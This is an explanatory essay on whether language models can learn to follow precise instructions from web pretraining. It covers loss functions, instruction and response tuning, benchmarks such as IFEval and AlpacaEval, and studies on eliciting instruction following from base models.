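# Can language models learn to follow precise instructions from ordinary web text, and why does the skill generalise poorly?

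## What it means to follow an instruction, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to respond to users' requests. Instruction following is the ability to produce the response a request describes, including details such as using no more than forty words, avoiding commas, or giving only the letter of the right answer. Current assistants clearly have a good deal of this ability. Researchers disagree about where it comes from, because most of a model's training consists of predicting ordinary web pages and books. They also disagree about how well it carries over to kinds of instruction that were not in the training.

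### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". After these words, a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats these steps to produce an assistant's whole answer.

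Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, written θ, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_t$ is the token that actually stands at position t and $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. If the text in the example really goes on with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it goes on with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. The less probability the model gave to the real continuation, the larger the penalty.

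The formula has no other terms, so it does not measure whether a sentence is true or whether a reply does what somebody asked. A model picks up facts and skills because they help with prediction. For example, it cannot reliably finish "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic. Many tasks can take the form of prediction if somebody writes the text so that the answer is its natural continuation. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one can classify a sentence as positive or negative by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

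### From base model to assistant

A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Given only the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", an example from Hewitt, Liu and colleagues' *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). Another request is a good prediction because such a line could easily appear on a web page in a list of similar requests.

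Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce two failures of this kind from early GPT models. A request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old led to "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" led to "The small dog crossed the road." Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Those models are old, but the behaviour comes from the kind of training. *LLM literacy series*, a university explainer, compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of the newer Ministral-3-8B and also describes the base version as continuing a piece of text. However, developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining, as Hewitt and colleagues warn,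 so a recent base model may answer more readily than the tiramisu example suggests.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant through further training, beginning with instruction tuning. In this stage, they train the model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. The loss is still the cross-entropy on the next token, but the text is different. Hewitt and colleagues write the objective as minimising −log $p_\theta$(response | instruction), averaged over the pairs. The model predicts the tokens of the response and receives the instruction as given. Special markers in the text show where the user's request begins and where the reply should start.

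Training on preferences or rewards follows. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's reworking of its base model GPT-3, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the whole sequence:

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers used them for instruction tuning. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
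2. For 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several responses from the model. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which response a person would prefer.
3. On 31,000 prompts the model then produced responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely.

All of this took less than 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Newer recipes often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from a check on the response, such as a word count, instead of a prediction of what people like. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a paper on testing models that handle images as well as text, lists this method among the attempts to improve precise instruction following. Here and below, a precise instruction is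 one that fixes a checkable property of the response: its length, its format, words it must not contain, or which answer to give.

### A test for following an instruction

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, a study of models that judge responses, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) point out that "instruction following" could mean serving the developer's preferences, or keeping to the letter of the text regardless of its intent. They use a minimal definition, under which a system follows instructions to the extent that it reliably avoids egregious violations under any common-sense reading. That works for their datasets, most of which pair a plainly good response with a plainly bad one. However, a response can meet this definition even if the instruction did not influence it. One of their examples begins "Name an animal that barks. Don't respond in all caps". If a model answers "A dog",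 the request about capitals may have had no effect, since the model was unlikely to answer in capitals anyway.

Under a stricter definition, which can be tested by experiment, a model follows instructions if changing only the instruction, with the input held fixed, changes the response in the way the new instruction describes. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) is based on this comparison. Its multiple-choice prompts all contain an instruction line, the question with its four options, a line telling the model to return only one letter, and the cue "Answer:", in that order. Only the instruction line differs between the two versions of a prompt.

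Suppose a prompt instructs a model to give the correct option for the question "Which planet is nearest the Sun?", with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. A model that merely continues text plausibly will tend to produce B, because in web quizzes the token after "Answer:" is usually the right letter. A model that has become good at the familiar task of answering quiz questions will also produce B, as will a model that follows the instruction, so we can't tell from this version alone which kind of model answered.

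Now the instruction line asks for an incorrect option. B is the default answer, meaning what the model would most likely produce if the specific instruction were absent, and both plausible continuation and skill at quizzes still favour it. Only following the instruction leads to A, C or D. An instruction of this sort, which asks for something other than the default answer, is a contrary instruction. (Plausible continuation and skill at the task come apart in a different way. Without the "Answer:" cue, a base model may well write the next question of the quiz, while a model with training in answering questions still gives an answer.)

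The version that asks for the correct option is needed as a control, because a model that can't answer astronomy questions might choose C both times and appear to follow the instruction to pick a wrong option. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore consider only questions the model answers correctly under the normal instruction. Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) is the share of these that the model still answers correctly when instructed not to. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, when the prompt asks for a wrong option, still chooses the right one on 60 of those 80. Its IFFR is 60/80, or 75%. In their experiments the rate was very high for the smallest models and mostly low for the largest.

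A model that ignored the instruction and picked letters at random would still choose the right one a quarter of the time, giving it an IFFR of about 25%. A middling score on multiple-choice questions is therefore hard to interpret, while a score close to zero is good evidence that the instruction had its effect. The scoring method also introduces a small artefact. The researchers count the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, even when its most probable next token is not a letter. This keeps the two versions comparable but hides some failures that a user would see.

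### A judge's preference and a program's check

Most studies report a benchmark score instead of running this paired comparison. The two most common kinds of benchmark measure rather different things.

AlpacaEval measures overall preference, using a procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). It has 805 instructions meant to represent what users typed into a public demonstration of an early chat model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model each respond to every instruction. A language model (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) judges each pair of responses and outputs the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, and 50% means parity.

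The judge favours long answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also the baseline, so its ordinary win rate was 50% by construction. When Dubois and colleagues told it to be as concise as possible, its win rate fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they used a logistic regression to split the judge's verdict into contributions from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. After the correction, the same model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.98, up from 0.94, with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses. The corrected score is a better proxy for what people like, but the judge still does not check word counts.

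Hewitt and colleagues use the length-controlled win rate as their working definition of instruction following. They compare each model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, and observe that typical base-model output wins a low single-digit percentage of the time, while reasonable responses win more than about 10%. This is a sensible test of whether a model answers like an assistant at all, but a much weaker guide to whether the answer meets any particular requirement.

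IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues presented in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), tests whether models follow verifiable constraints, meaning requirements that a short program can check. The researchers chose 25 types, such as including or avoiding certain words, writing at least a given number of sentences, using an exact number of bullet points, putting everything in lower case, and ending with a given phrase. To build the 541 prompts, they attached one to three constraints to an ordinary request, removed contradictory combinations, had a language model rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand. They had the prompts rephrased so that a good score would not merely reflect familiarity with one wording.

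Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If the prompt says to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore give a strict score and a loose one. The loose score accepts a response if any of eight versions of it passes, including versions without the asterisks, the first line or the last line. It can also accept a response that should fail, since cutting the first line may bring an overlong response under its limit. They report both scores by requirement and by prompt. On the strict score, GPT-4 in 2023 met 83.57% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 76.89% of the prompts.

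A pass on IFEval does not always show that the instruction affected the response. One sample prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The response gives three short facts, but almost any answer would have stayed under the limit, and IFEval does not run the prompt without the limit for comparison. A pass leaves little doubt when the instruction bans commas or requires lower case throughout, because ordinary English prose seldom meets those requirements by accident.

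An invented case shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose the instruction is "Explain why the sky is blue in fewer than 30 words. Do not use any commas." One response reads:

> Sunlight looks white but is a mixture of colours. As it passes through the atmosphere, air molecules scatter blue light far more strongly than red, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky. At sunset the light crosses more air and loses most of its blue on the way, so the reds remain.

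Another reads:

> Air scatters blue light more than red light. That scattered blue reaches your eyes from all directions.

The longer response is the better explanation, and a judge who weighs overall quality could easily prefer it. It has 56 words and five commas, so IFEval's programs would fail it on both counts. The shorter one passes. So would "Blue blue blue", which no judge would choose. (A careful judge might mark the longer response down for breaking the rules. How heavily it does so depends on the judge, and the win rate does not reveal it.)

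Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) compares methods for selecting a small, high-quality subset of an instruction-tuning dataset. It reports that the selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but not on IFEval, where training on the full dataset consistently did better.

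## The argument that web text cannot teach reliable instruction following

Because the pretraining loss rewards nothing but prediction, pretraining will teach a model to obey instructions only so far as obeying them improves its predictions of web pages and books. A common argument holds that the improvement is tiny. It has four steps:

1. Pretraining rewards the likely continuation of a text, whatever that continuation is.
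2. In web text, an instruction often stands on the page without anybody carrying it out. Where somebody does carry it out, the obedient text is usually also the default answer.
3. The data therefore barely distinguish the rule "do what the instruction says" from the rule "write what usually comes here".
4. The second rule predicts almost as well and also covers the rest of the web, so training puts little pressure on a model to learn the first.

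The best-known short version of the argument comes from Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper. They called the language-modelling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, adds that the world has plenty of books, articles and papers, but "not nearly enough text exists in the form of Q&A". *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still repeats the claim that base models cannot follow arbitrary instructions without further training, although the evidence it cites is the GPT-3 paper of 2020.

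The argument is strongest for precise instructions, as the quiz question about the planet nearest the Sun shows. Web quizzes give Mercury whether or not a line above the question asks for the correct answer, so a model that ignored the line would predict these pages almost as well as one that used it. Ignoring the line would make predictions worse only on pages that asked for a wrong answer and then gave one, and such pages must be rare.

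### How much web text pairs a request with its fulfilment

Step 2 is a claim about what the web contains, so counting can test at least part of it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained a small classifier to imitate its labels and ran that on everything. (The small classifier agreed with the large model on about 92% of the pages where the large model was fairly confident, so the shares are approximate.) These are the formats that matter most here, with the three largest for comparison:

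| Format | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
| Tutorials, including recipes | 3.6% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |
| Documentation, including source code | 0.6% |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 0.4% |

Only the question-and-answer forums and the lists of frequently asked questions consist of requests and replies by design, and together they make up 1.2% of the text. Tutorials are three times as common and full of imperatives. But after "Whisk the egg yolks with the sugar" a recipe gives the next step, and the whisking happens in somebody's kitchen. Line by line, a tutorial teaches that an instruction comes after an instruction. (Taken whole it teaches something more useful, since a page headed "How to make tiramisu" does go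 on to explain how to make tiramisu.)

Even a small share of the web is a lot of text. *CCQA* (Huber, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2021) extracted about 130 million question-answer pairs from thirteen Common Crawl snapshots, 55 million of them unique. It used only pages whose owners had marked up the questions and answers in a standard format for search engines, so the web contains more such pairs than it found. The average question has 43 words and the average answer 57, so the unique pairs contain roughly 5.5 billion words. Only 5.9% of the questions had no answer. Annotators read 400 of the pairs and judged that 82% made sense as a pair, but they did not check whether the answers were true.

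Exam-style material is harder to find. *MAmmoTH2* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes it as "highly dispersed" across the web. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 examples from quiz and exam sites and used it to search Common Crawl for similar pages. After several rounds of filtering they had 18 million documents, and a language model found natural question-answer pairs in only 30% of them, about 5 million pairs in all. Advertisements and other unrelated page content surrounded the pairs, and many of the answers came without any explanation.

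The shares also depend on how a developer cleans the text. Wettig and colleagues examined a popular quality filter that favours pages resembling conversations with GPT-4, and found that it raises the share of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6%. An older filter, used in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), deleted every page that contained a curly bracket, which removed much of the web's program code along with its comments. Developers can also create the missing pairs of instructions and answers from ordinary documents, as *FineInstructions* (2026) does.

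The first half of step 2 is therefore too strong. Many requests on the web do get fulfilled, and a model trained on trillions of tokens will see millions of them. The counts don't test the second half, that obedience coincides with the default answer, because they all cover questions and answers in general. In Huber and colleagues' English pairs, "what" accounts for 36% of the question words and "how" for 30%, which suggests that people want information and don't much care about its form. None of the three studies counted how often a page sets a word limit, forbids a word or asks for an unusual answer and then shows somebody complying. The argument rests on a guess, which I share, that this seldom happens for most formats.

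Program code is the most promising exception. A comment at the top of a function often specifies something precise, and the code beneath it either does that or does not. OpenAI's Codex learned from Python code by predicting the next token, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) prints some of its attempts at test problems. One problem asks for a function that returns the longest string in a list, or the first of them if several tie. One attempt sorts the strings by length and returns the last one, which finds a longest string but breaks the rule about ties. Other attempts get the rule right. Prediction alone can evidently teach a model to meet a precise requirement some of the time, at least when the training text is code, which usually does what its comments describe.

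### A weak signal and a wrong target

If contrary instructions are rare in web text, this could hurt instruction following in two ways, and more training fixes only one of them. The numbers in the next few paragraphs are invented for illustration.

Divide the training text into passages of 200 tokens, and suppose that in 1 passage in 1,000 there is an instruction whose obedient continuation differs from the default. In those passages the writers always comply. A model that ignores the instruction gives the obedient text a probability of 0.1, and a model that heeds it gives 0.9. Heeding the instruction then lowers the loss on such a passage by

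$$\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

nats, the unit of the loss when the logarithm is natural. Averaged over all passages, the gain is 0.001 × ln 9, or about 0.0022 nats. If the model's loss is 2 nats a token, its total loss on a passage is 400 nats, and learning to heed instructions removes about one part in 180,000 of that. A small model can do far better by improving its grammar or its stock of facts. This is a weak signal.

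A weak signal still favours instruction following, though. A trillion tokens contain 5 billion such passages, and 5 million of them would include a contrary instruction that somebody obeyed. As a model grows and exhausts the easier gains, small ones make up more of what is left to learn. The calculation probably also understates the gain, because it counts only the passages where obedience and default differ. If the same internal machinery also helps a model predict exam answers, translations and commented code, the total gain from learning it is larger.

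Now change one assumption. Writers comply with contrary instructions only half of the time, and otherwise they write the default text. If the model gives compliance a probability of q, its expected loss on that choice is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A model with q = 0.9 has an expected loss of about 1.20. Pretraining would therefore push an obedient model back towards complying half of the time. More data would only estimate the half more exactly, and a larger model would fit it more closely. In general the best q is simply the share of writers who comply. This is a wrong target, and scale cannot cure it.

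Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, drew the same distinction for false statements. When asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643, GPT-3 answered 14812. Web text does not favour that answer, and a model that learned its training data better would make fewer such mistakes. But many people have written that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered with a remark about what mirrors are, and the largest predicted the seven years of bad luck. On 817 questions of this kind, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

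Those results need some care because more than half of the questions had passed through a filter that removed the ones GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the set was designed to be hard for large models. However, when Lin and colleagues kept the sentence patterns but removed the misconceptions, larger models did better, which supports their explanation that the large models were imitating popular error. The models are also old, but the prediction that a different kind of training should help where size did not still applies. Such training did help InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues report gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

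The Codex paper reports a version of the experiment that includes an actual instruction. The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each after three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the difference grew with the size of the model. Adding a comment that told it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped a little. The researchers thought it unlikely that the strange prompts had merely confused the model, because its training code came from GitHub, which has plenty of poor code.

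*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes this result as unwanted imitation, since buggy code in real repositories is probably followed by more buggy code. It also notes that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but fell further short of their own best performance. I take this as fair evidence that the training target is wrong, because a comment asking for good code in the middle of a bad file probably didn't change what programmers wrote next.

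However, real models do not match the ideal predictor in the illustration. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models generated buggy versions more often than fixed ones, even though their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall. The fixed versions did score higher on one measure of probability, the lowest that the model gave to any token in the snippet. So the frequencies in a model's data are not enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on how tokens are picked. If a program always picks the more probable of two continuations, a model that gives compliance a probability of 0.6 will always comply, and one that gives it 0.4 never will.

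### Predicting people who comply

The wrong-target argument has a gap, which is also the best objection to step 3. The figure of one half was an average over all contexts, but a good predictor estimates a separate rate for each kind of context it can tell apart.

Suppose half of the contrary instructions appear in model answers to exams, where writers comply 95% of the time, and half in comment threads, where they comply 5% of the time. The average compliance rate is still 50%, but a model that can recognise an exam does best by giving compliance a probability of 0.95 there and 0.05 in the threads. This cuts its expected loss on the choice from 0.69 nats to about 0.20. To do this, the model has to work out which continuation would comply. For example, it cannot put 95% of its probability on a sentence without the letter "e" unless it represents the ban on "e" internally. So a model that predicts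 what people who follow instructions will write must be able to follow those instructions itself, at least in the kinds of text where those people write.

If so, the natural reply to step 4 is that a user can bring out the ability by making the prompt look like text from such a place. In Patel's example, the user begins the text with "This is a 1000 word essay on..." and lets the model continue, instead of asking for a 1,000-word essay. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) suggests that base models may learn the relation between instructions and responses from threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models already contain such a mapping.

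Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request, closed about two-fifths of the gap between it and the largest InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses 85% of the time over those of plain GPT-3, and 71% of the time over those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, where 50% would be parity. The contractors were judging overall quality, and GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the fraction should not be applied to current models or to precise instructions.

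More generally, a prompt can only select a context that the training text contains or that the model can extrapolate to. People who announce a 1,000-word essay do not usually stop at exactly 1,000 words, so Patel's prompt should select text of only approximately that length. The prompt for the quiz with wrong answers would have to resemble a page where someone asks for wrong answers and gets them, perhaps a party game. Users of an assistant, however, expect an instruction to work without having to choose a genre first.

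I think the argument supports a narrower claim than the one in the heading. Web text can teach a model to carry out instructions, because some of the people who write it carry out instructions and the model has to predict what they write. But it gives the model much less pressure to treat every instruction as one that will be followed, so the argument supports doubt only about whether the model will follow instructions reliably.

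### The Turking Test

The first serious attempt to test a base model on instructions seemed to support the stronger claim. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) wrote instructions of varying difficulty and tested them on GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had applied for access to GPT-3 but had not received it. The test is named after the "turkers" who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three of its tasks copied jobs in which turkers write examples for the language datasets SNLI, SQuAD and NewsQA.

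| Instruction | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| SNLI: from a photo caption, write one certainly true, one possibly true and one certainly false caption | 0.4% |
| SQuAD: write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph answers | 0.2% |
| NewsQA: write short-answer questions about the highlights of a news story | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as plurals that start with a vowel | 3.5% |
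| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |
| Write the nth character of a sentence | 1.3% |

Efrat and Levy scored the model generously. They tuned the wording of each instruction to suit it, let it write an introduction, ignored anything after a valid answer, and reported the better score from two ways of picking tokens for each task. A program that always wrote "the" would have scored 6.4% on the nth-word task, and one that always wrote "e" would have scored 13.8% on the nth-character task. People have little trouble with this kind of work. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), people responded to similar crowdsourcing instructions with more than 96% accuracy.

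Many of the errors were what one would expect if the argument were correct. GPT-2 continued the news story with more highlights in 24% of a sample of NewsQA outputs, and wrote further instructions in 19% of the SNLI sample. The NewsQA instructions prohibited "why" questions and most "how" questions, but 49% of the outputs contained one.

That last figure is more informative than the very low scores at the bottom of the table. A model can fail to write the ninth word because it ignores the instruction or because it can't count to nine, and the nth-character task is harder still for a system that receives tokens instead of letters. Efrat and Levy had no control for this, of the sort that the IFFR gets by keeping only questions the model can answer. Starting a question with "when" instead of "why" takes hardly any skill, so there the instruction itself is the likelier point of failure. (It would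 be better evidence with a second run that left out the ban, to show how many "why" questions GPT-2 wrote without it.)

Efrat and Levy closed with two possible explanations. A larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better. Alternatively, as Bender and Koller had argued earlier that year, models might need grounding, a connection between words and the world beyond text, before they could learn to follow instructions.

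Comparisons of later models distinguish between these explanations fairly well, although they use other tasks and give no new scores on the Turking Test. Within the first explanation, instructional data helped more than size in the clearest early comparison. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, slightly smaller than the GPT-2 of the Turking Test, to those of the full GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably. Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments suggest that size helps too, since the IFFR fell from the smallest models to the largest.

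Most of this progress did not require grounding. InstructGPT was trained without images or actions in the world, although its contractors' rankings could be considered a kind of contact with the world. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports gains on tasks without worked examples after supervised training on text alone, without human rankings. These experiments don't show whether perfect reliability would require something beyond text.

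The success of instructional data also fits the distinction between the two failures. Adding more web pages would have strengthened a weak signal without changing the proportion of writers who complied with instructions. The contractors who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations complied nearly every time because they were hired to, so training on their text gave the model a different target.

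## Whether the ability is already present after pretraining

The contractors' demonstrations made InstructGPT much better at doing what users asked. They may have taught the model an ability that GPT-3 lacked. Or they may have elicited an ability GPT-3 already had, to work out what a request called for, but rarely used because other continuations were more likely. Both would produce the same behaviour, so experimenters look at the tuning data. If a model shows a skill after tuning on data that lacked the information the skill requires, the skill must have come from pretraining.

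The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that tuning almost entirely draws out abilities the model already has, mainly by selecting the style and format of its responses. It comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Chunting Zhou and others (not the Zhou group behind IFEval). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes LIMA's claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". The LIMA researchers trained a base model on only about 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on answering questions from the scientific literature.

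*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) splits the hypothesis into three claims: a model's knowledge comes entirely from pretraining, tuning mainly changes style and adds no new capabilities, and a small number of examples is enough to reach the model's best performance. The third claim could be false even if the other two are true, since bringing out an existing ability reliably might take a large number of examples.

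### Tuning on responses alone

A thousand pairs is not many, but each pair still shows the model an instruction and the response it should lead to. Hewitt and colleagues removed this information as well. Their method, response tuning, keeps the loss used in instruction tuning but replaces every instruction with an empty string, written ∅. For k responses, $y_1$ to $y_k$, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid \varnothing)$$

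Response tuning trains a model on good responses without the instructions they answer. It therefore directly estimates only p(y), the probability of a response y in general, and not p(y | x), the probability of y given an instruction x.

The researchers applied response tuning and instruction tuning to two base models, using the 1,030 training examples in the LIMA dataset, and compared the results on AlpacaEval. The response-tuned Llama-2-7B beat the instruction-tuned version 43.3% of the time, while the untuned base model beat it 2.4% of the time. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The OLMo result is more informative because the model's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining text.

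Two less interesting explanations failed when tested. Some training responses begin by restating the question, which would give the model part of the missing instruction. GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 such responses, and OLMo's win rate after training on the new version was 43.3%, almost unchanged. The words "user" and "assistant" in the formatting markers might also have indicated what to do. With the letters A and B in their place, Llama's win rate was still 41.8%.

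A base model could rank a fitting response to a request above an unfitting one and still rarely produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" the possible continuations are another request, a tiramisu recipe and a short life of Darwin, with probabilities in the ratio 90,000 to 900 to 1. The recipe is 900 times as likely as the biography, but the model will nearly always write another request. If response tuning then makes everything that looks like an assistant's response 1,000 times as likely, the ratio becomes 90,000 to 900,000 to 1,000, and the model writes the recipe about 91% of the time. The tuning included nothing about tiramisu and left the recipe 900 times as likely as the biography.

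Hewitt and colleagues tested the assumption that base models already have such a preference. They took pairs of examples from Alpaca, another instruction-tuning dataset, and asked how often

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

where response′ is a good response to some other instruction. The base Llama-2-7B preferred the right response 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning therefore did nothing to improve this preference. The test probably understates it in all four models, because the probability of a text falls with every token, so a short response to the wrong question can beat a long response to the right one.

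*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, by An, Kim and Kim, reports the same effect in four newer base models and adds human ratings. Raters found 5% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's responses acceptable, compared with 97% after response tuning on the Alpaca data and 99% after ordinary instruction tuning. Prompting also worked, and four sample responses without their instructions led to responses of about the same quality as the same four with their instructions.

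An and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the model had to work out for itself which requests to refuse, rather than just match the topic. They mixed 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary Alpaca responses, again without showing the requests. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 then refused 88% of unsafe requests, compared with 92% when it had also seen the requests in training and 42% when it had seen no refusals and no requests. The 2-billion-parameter version refused only 45%, compared with 90% when it had seen the requests. So only the larger model could largely work out the connection between unsafe requests and refusals without being shown it.

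### Tuning on a single task

Response tuning still shows the model a broad range of good responses. To find out whether that was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same two base models on narrow sets of pairs and tested them on general instructions. These are the win rates against the models tuned on LIMA:

| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 requests for Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
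| 1,000 school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems, each requested by title | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes, each requested by name | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games, each from two players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems gave fairly ordinary answers to general questions, rather than replying in verse or breaking down. The model tuned on chess games did not generalise this way. Asked how the US states got their names, it produced a game beginning with the king's pawn, and nearly all its other outputs were games too. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games usually open with one of a few moves. Once the model has learned that its response almost certainly starts with one of them, the request has little chance to change it.

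The broad answers still showed traces of the narrow training. On instructions that resembled school maths, the maths-tuned model used the format of its training data. On most others it answered normally but added four hash signs and a number, because every answer in the maths dataset ends that way. Such a model could score quite well when judged on overall quality, but it would fail IFEval's instruction to end with a given phrase.

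### Three hand-written rules

If so many kinds of training produce instruction following, the necessary change to the base model may be simple. An earlier study found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the change is simple. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and the other 5% could still be very hard to find. Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried to write the change by hand.

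Their adapter leaves the base model's parameters alone and adjusts its probabilities. For a possible next token w after a text x,

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The rules give each token a score s, which has the effect of multiplying the base model's probability by $e^s$ before this rescaling. There are three rules:

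1. The score of the token that ends the response rises steadily with length. After 50 tokens it is 3, which makes ending about 20 times as likely. After 200 tokens it is 12, a factor of about 160,000.
2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score throughout. "I" gets −5, which makes it about 150 times less likely, because the base model often used it to begin a mistaken refusal. "Should" gets −6. Exclamation marks and some formatting symbols get +1.
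3. Every token already used gets −1.5, which cuts its probability to less than a quarter and discourages repetition.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of the time, about as often as its best single-task version. Removing the rule about endings reduced the win rate to 10.4%, removing the rule about repetition to 14.3%, and removing the fixed scores to 16.3%.

The rules don't depend on what the user wants. In the code printed with the paper, the repetition penalty also covers the words of the instruction, but this doesn't make the instruction easier to follow. Any connection between the request and the response must therefore come from the base model. This is probably the clearest evidence for elicitation, although the answers are often poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three of them and consider only one, an explanation of kickball, really good.

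### Tuning on continuations of web pages

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, went further and used data without any requests or replies. They cut 80,000 web texts in two at random points, had GPT-4 Turbo continue the first part, and tuned base models on the results. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scored the responses out of 10. The base Mistral-7B scored 3.73 and the tuned version scored 7.29, higher than the official instruction-tuned version from the same release, which scored 6.84.

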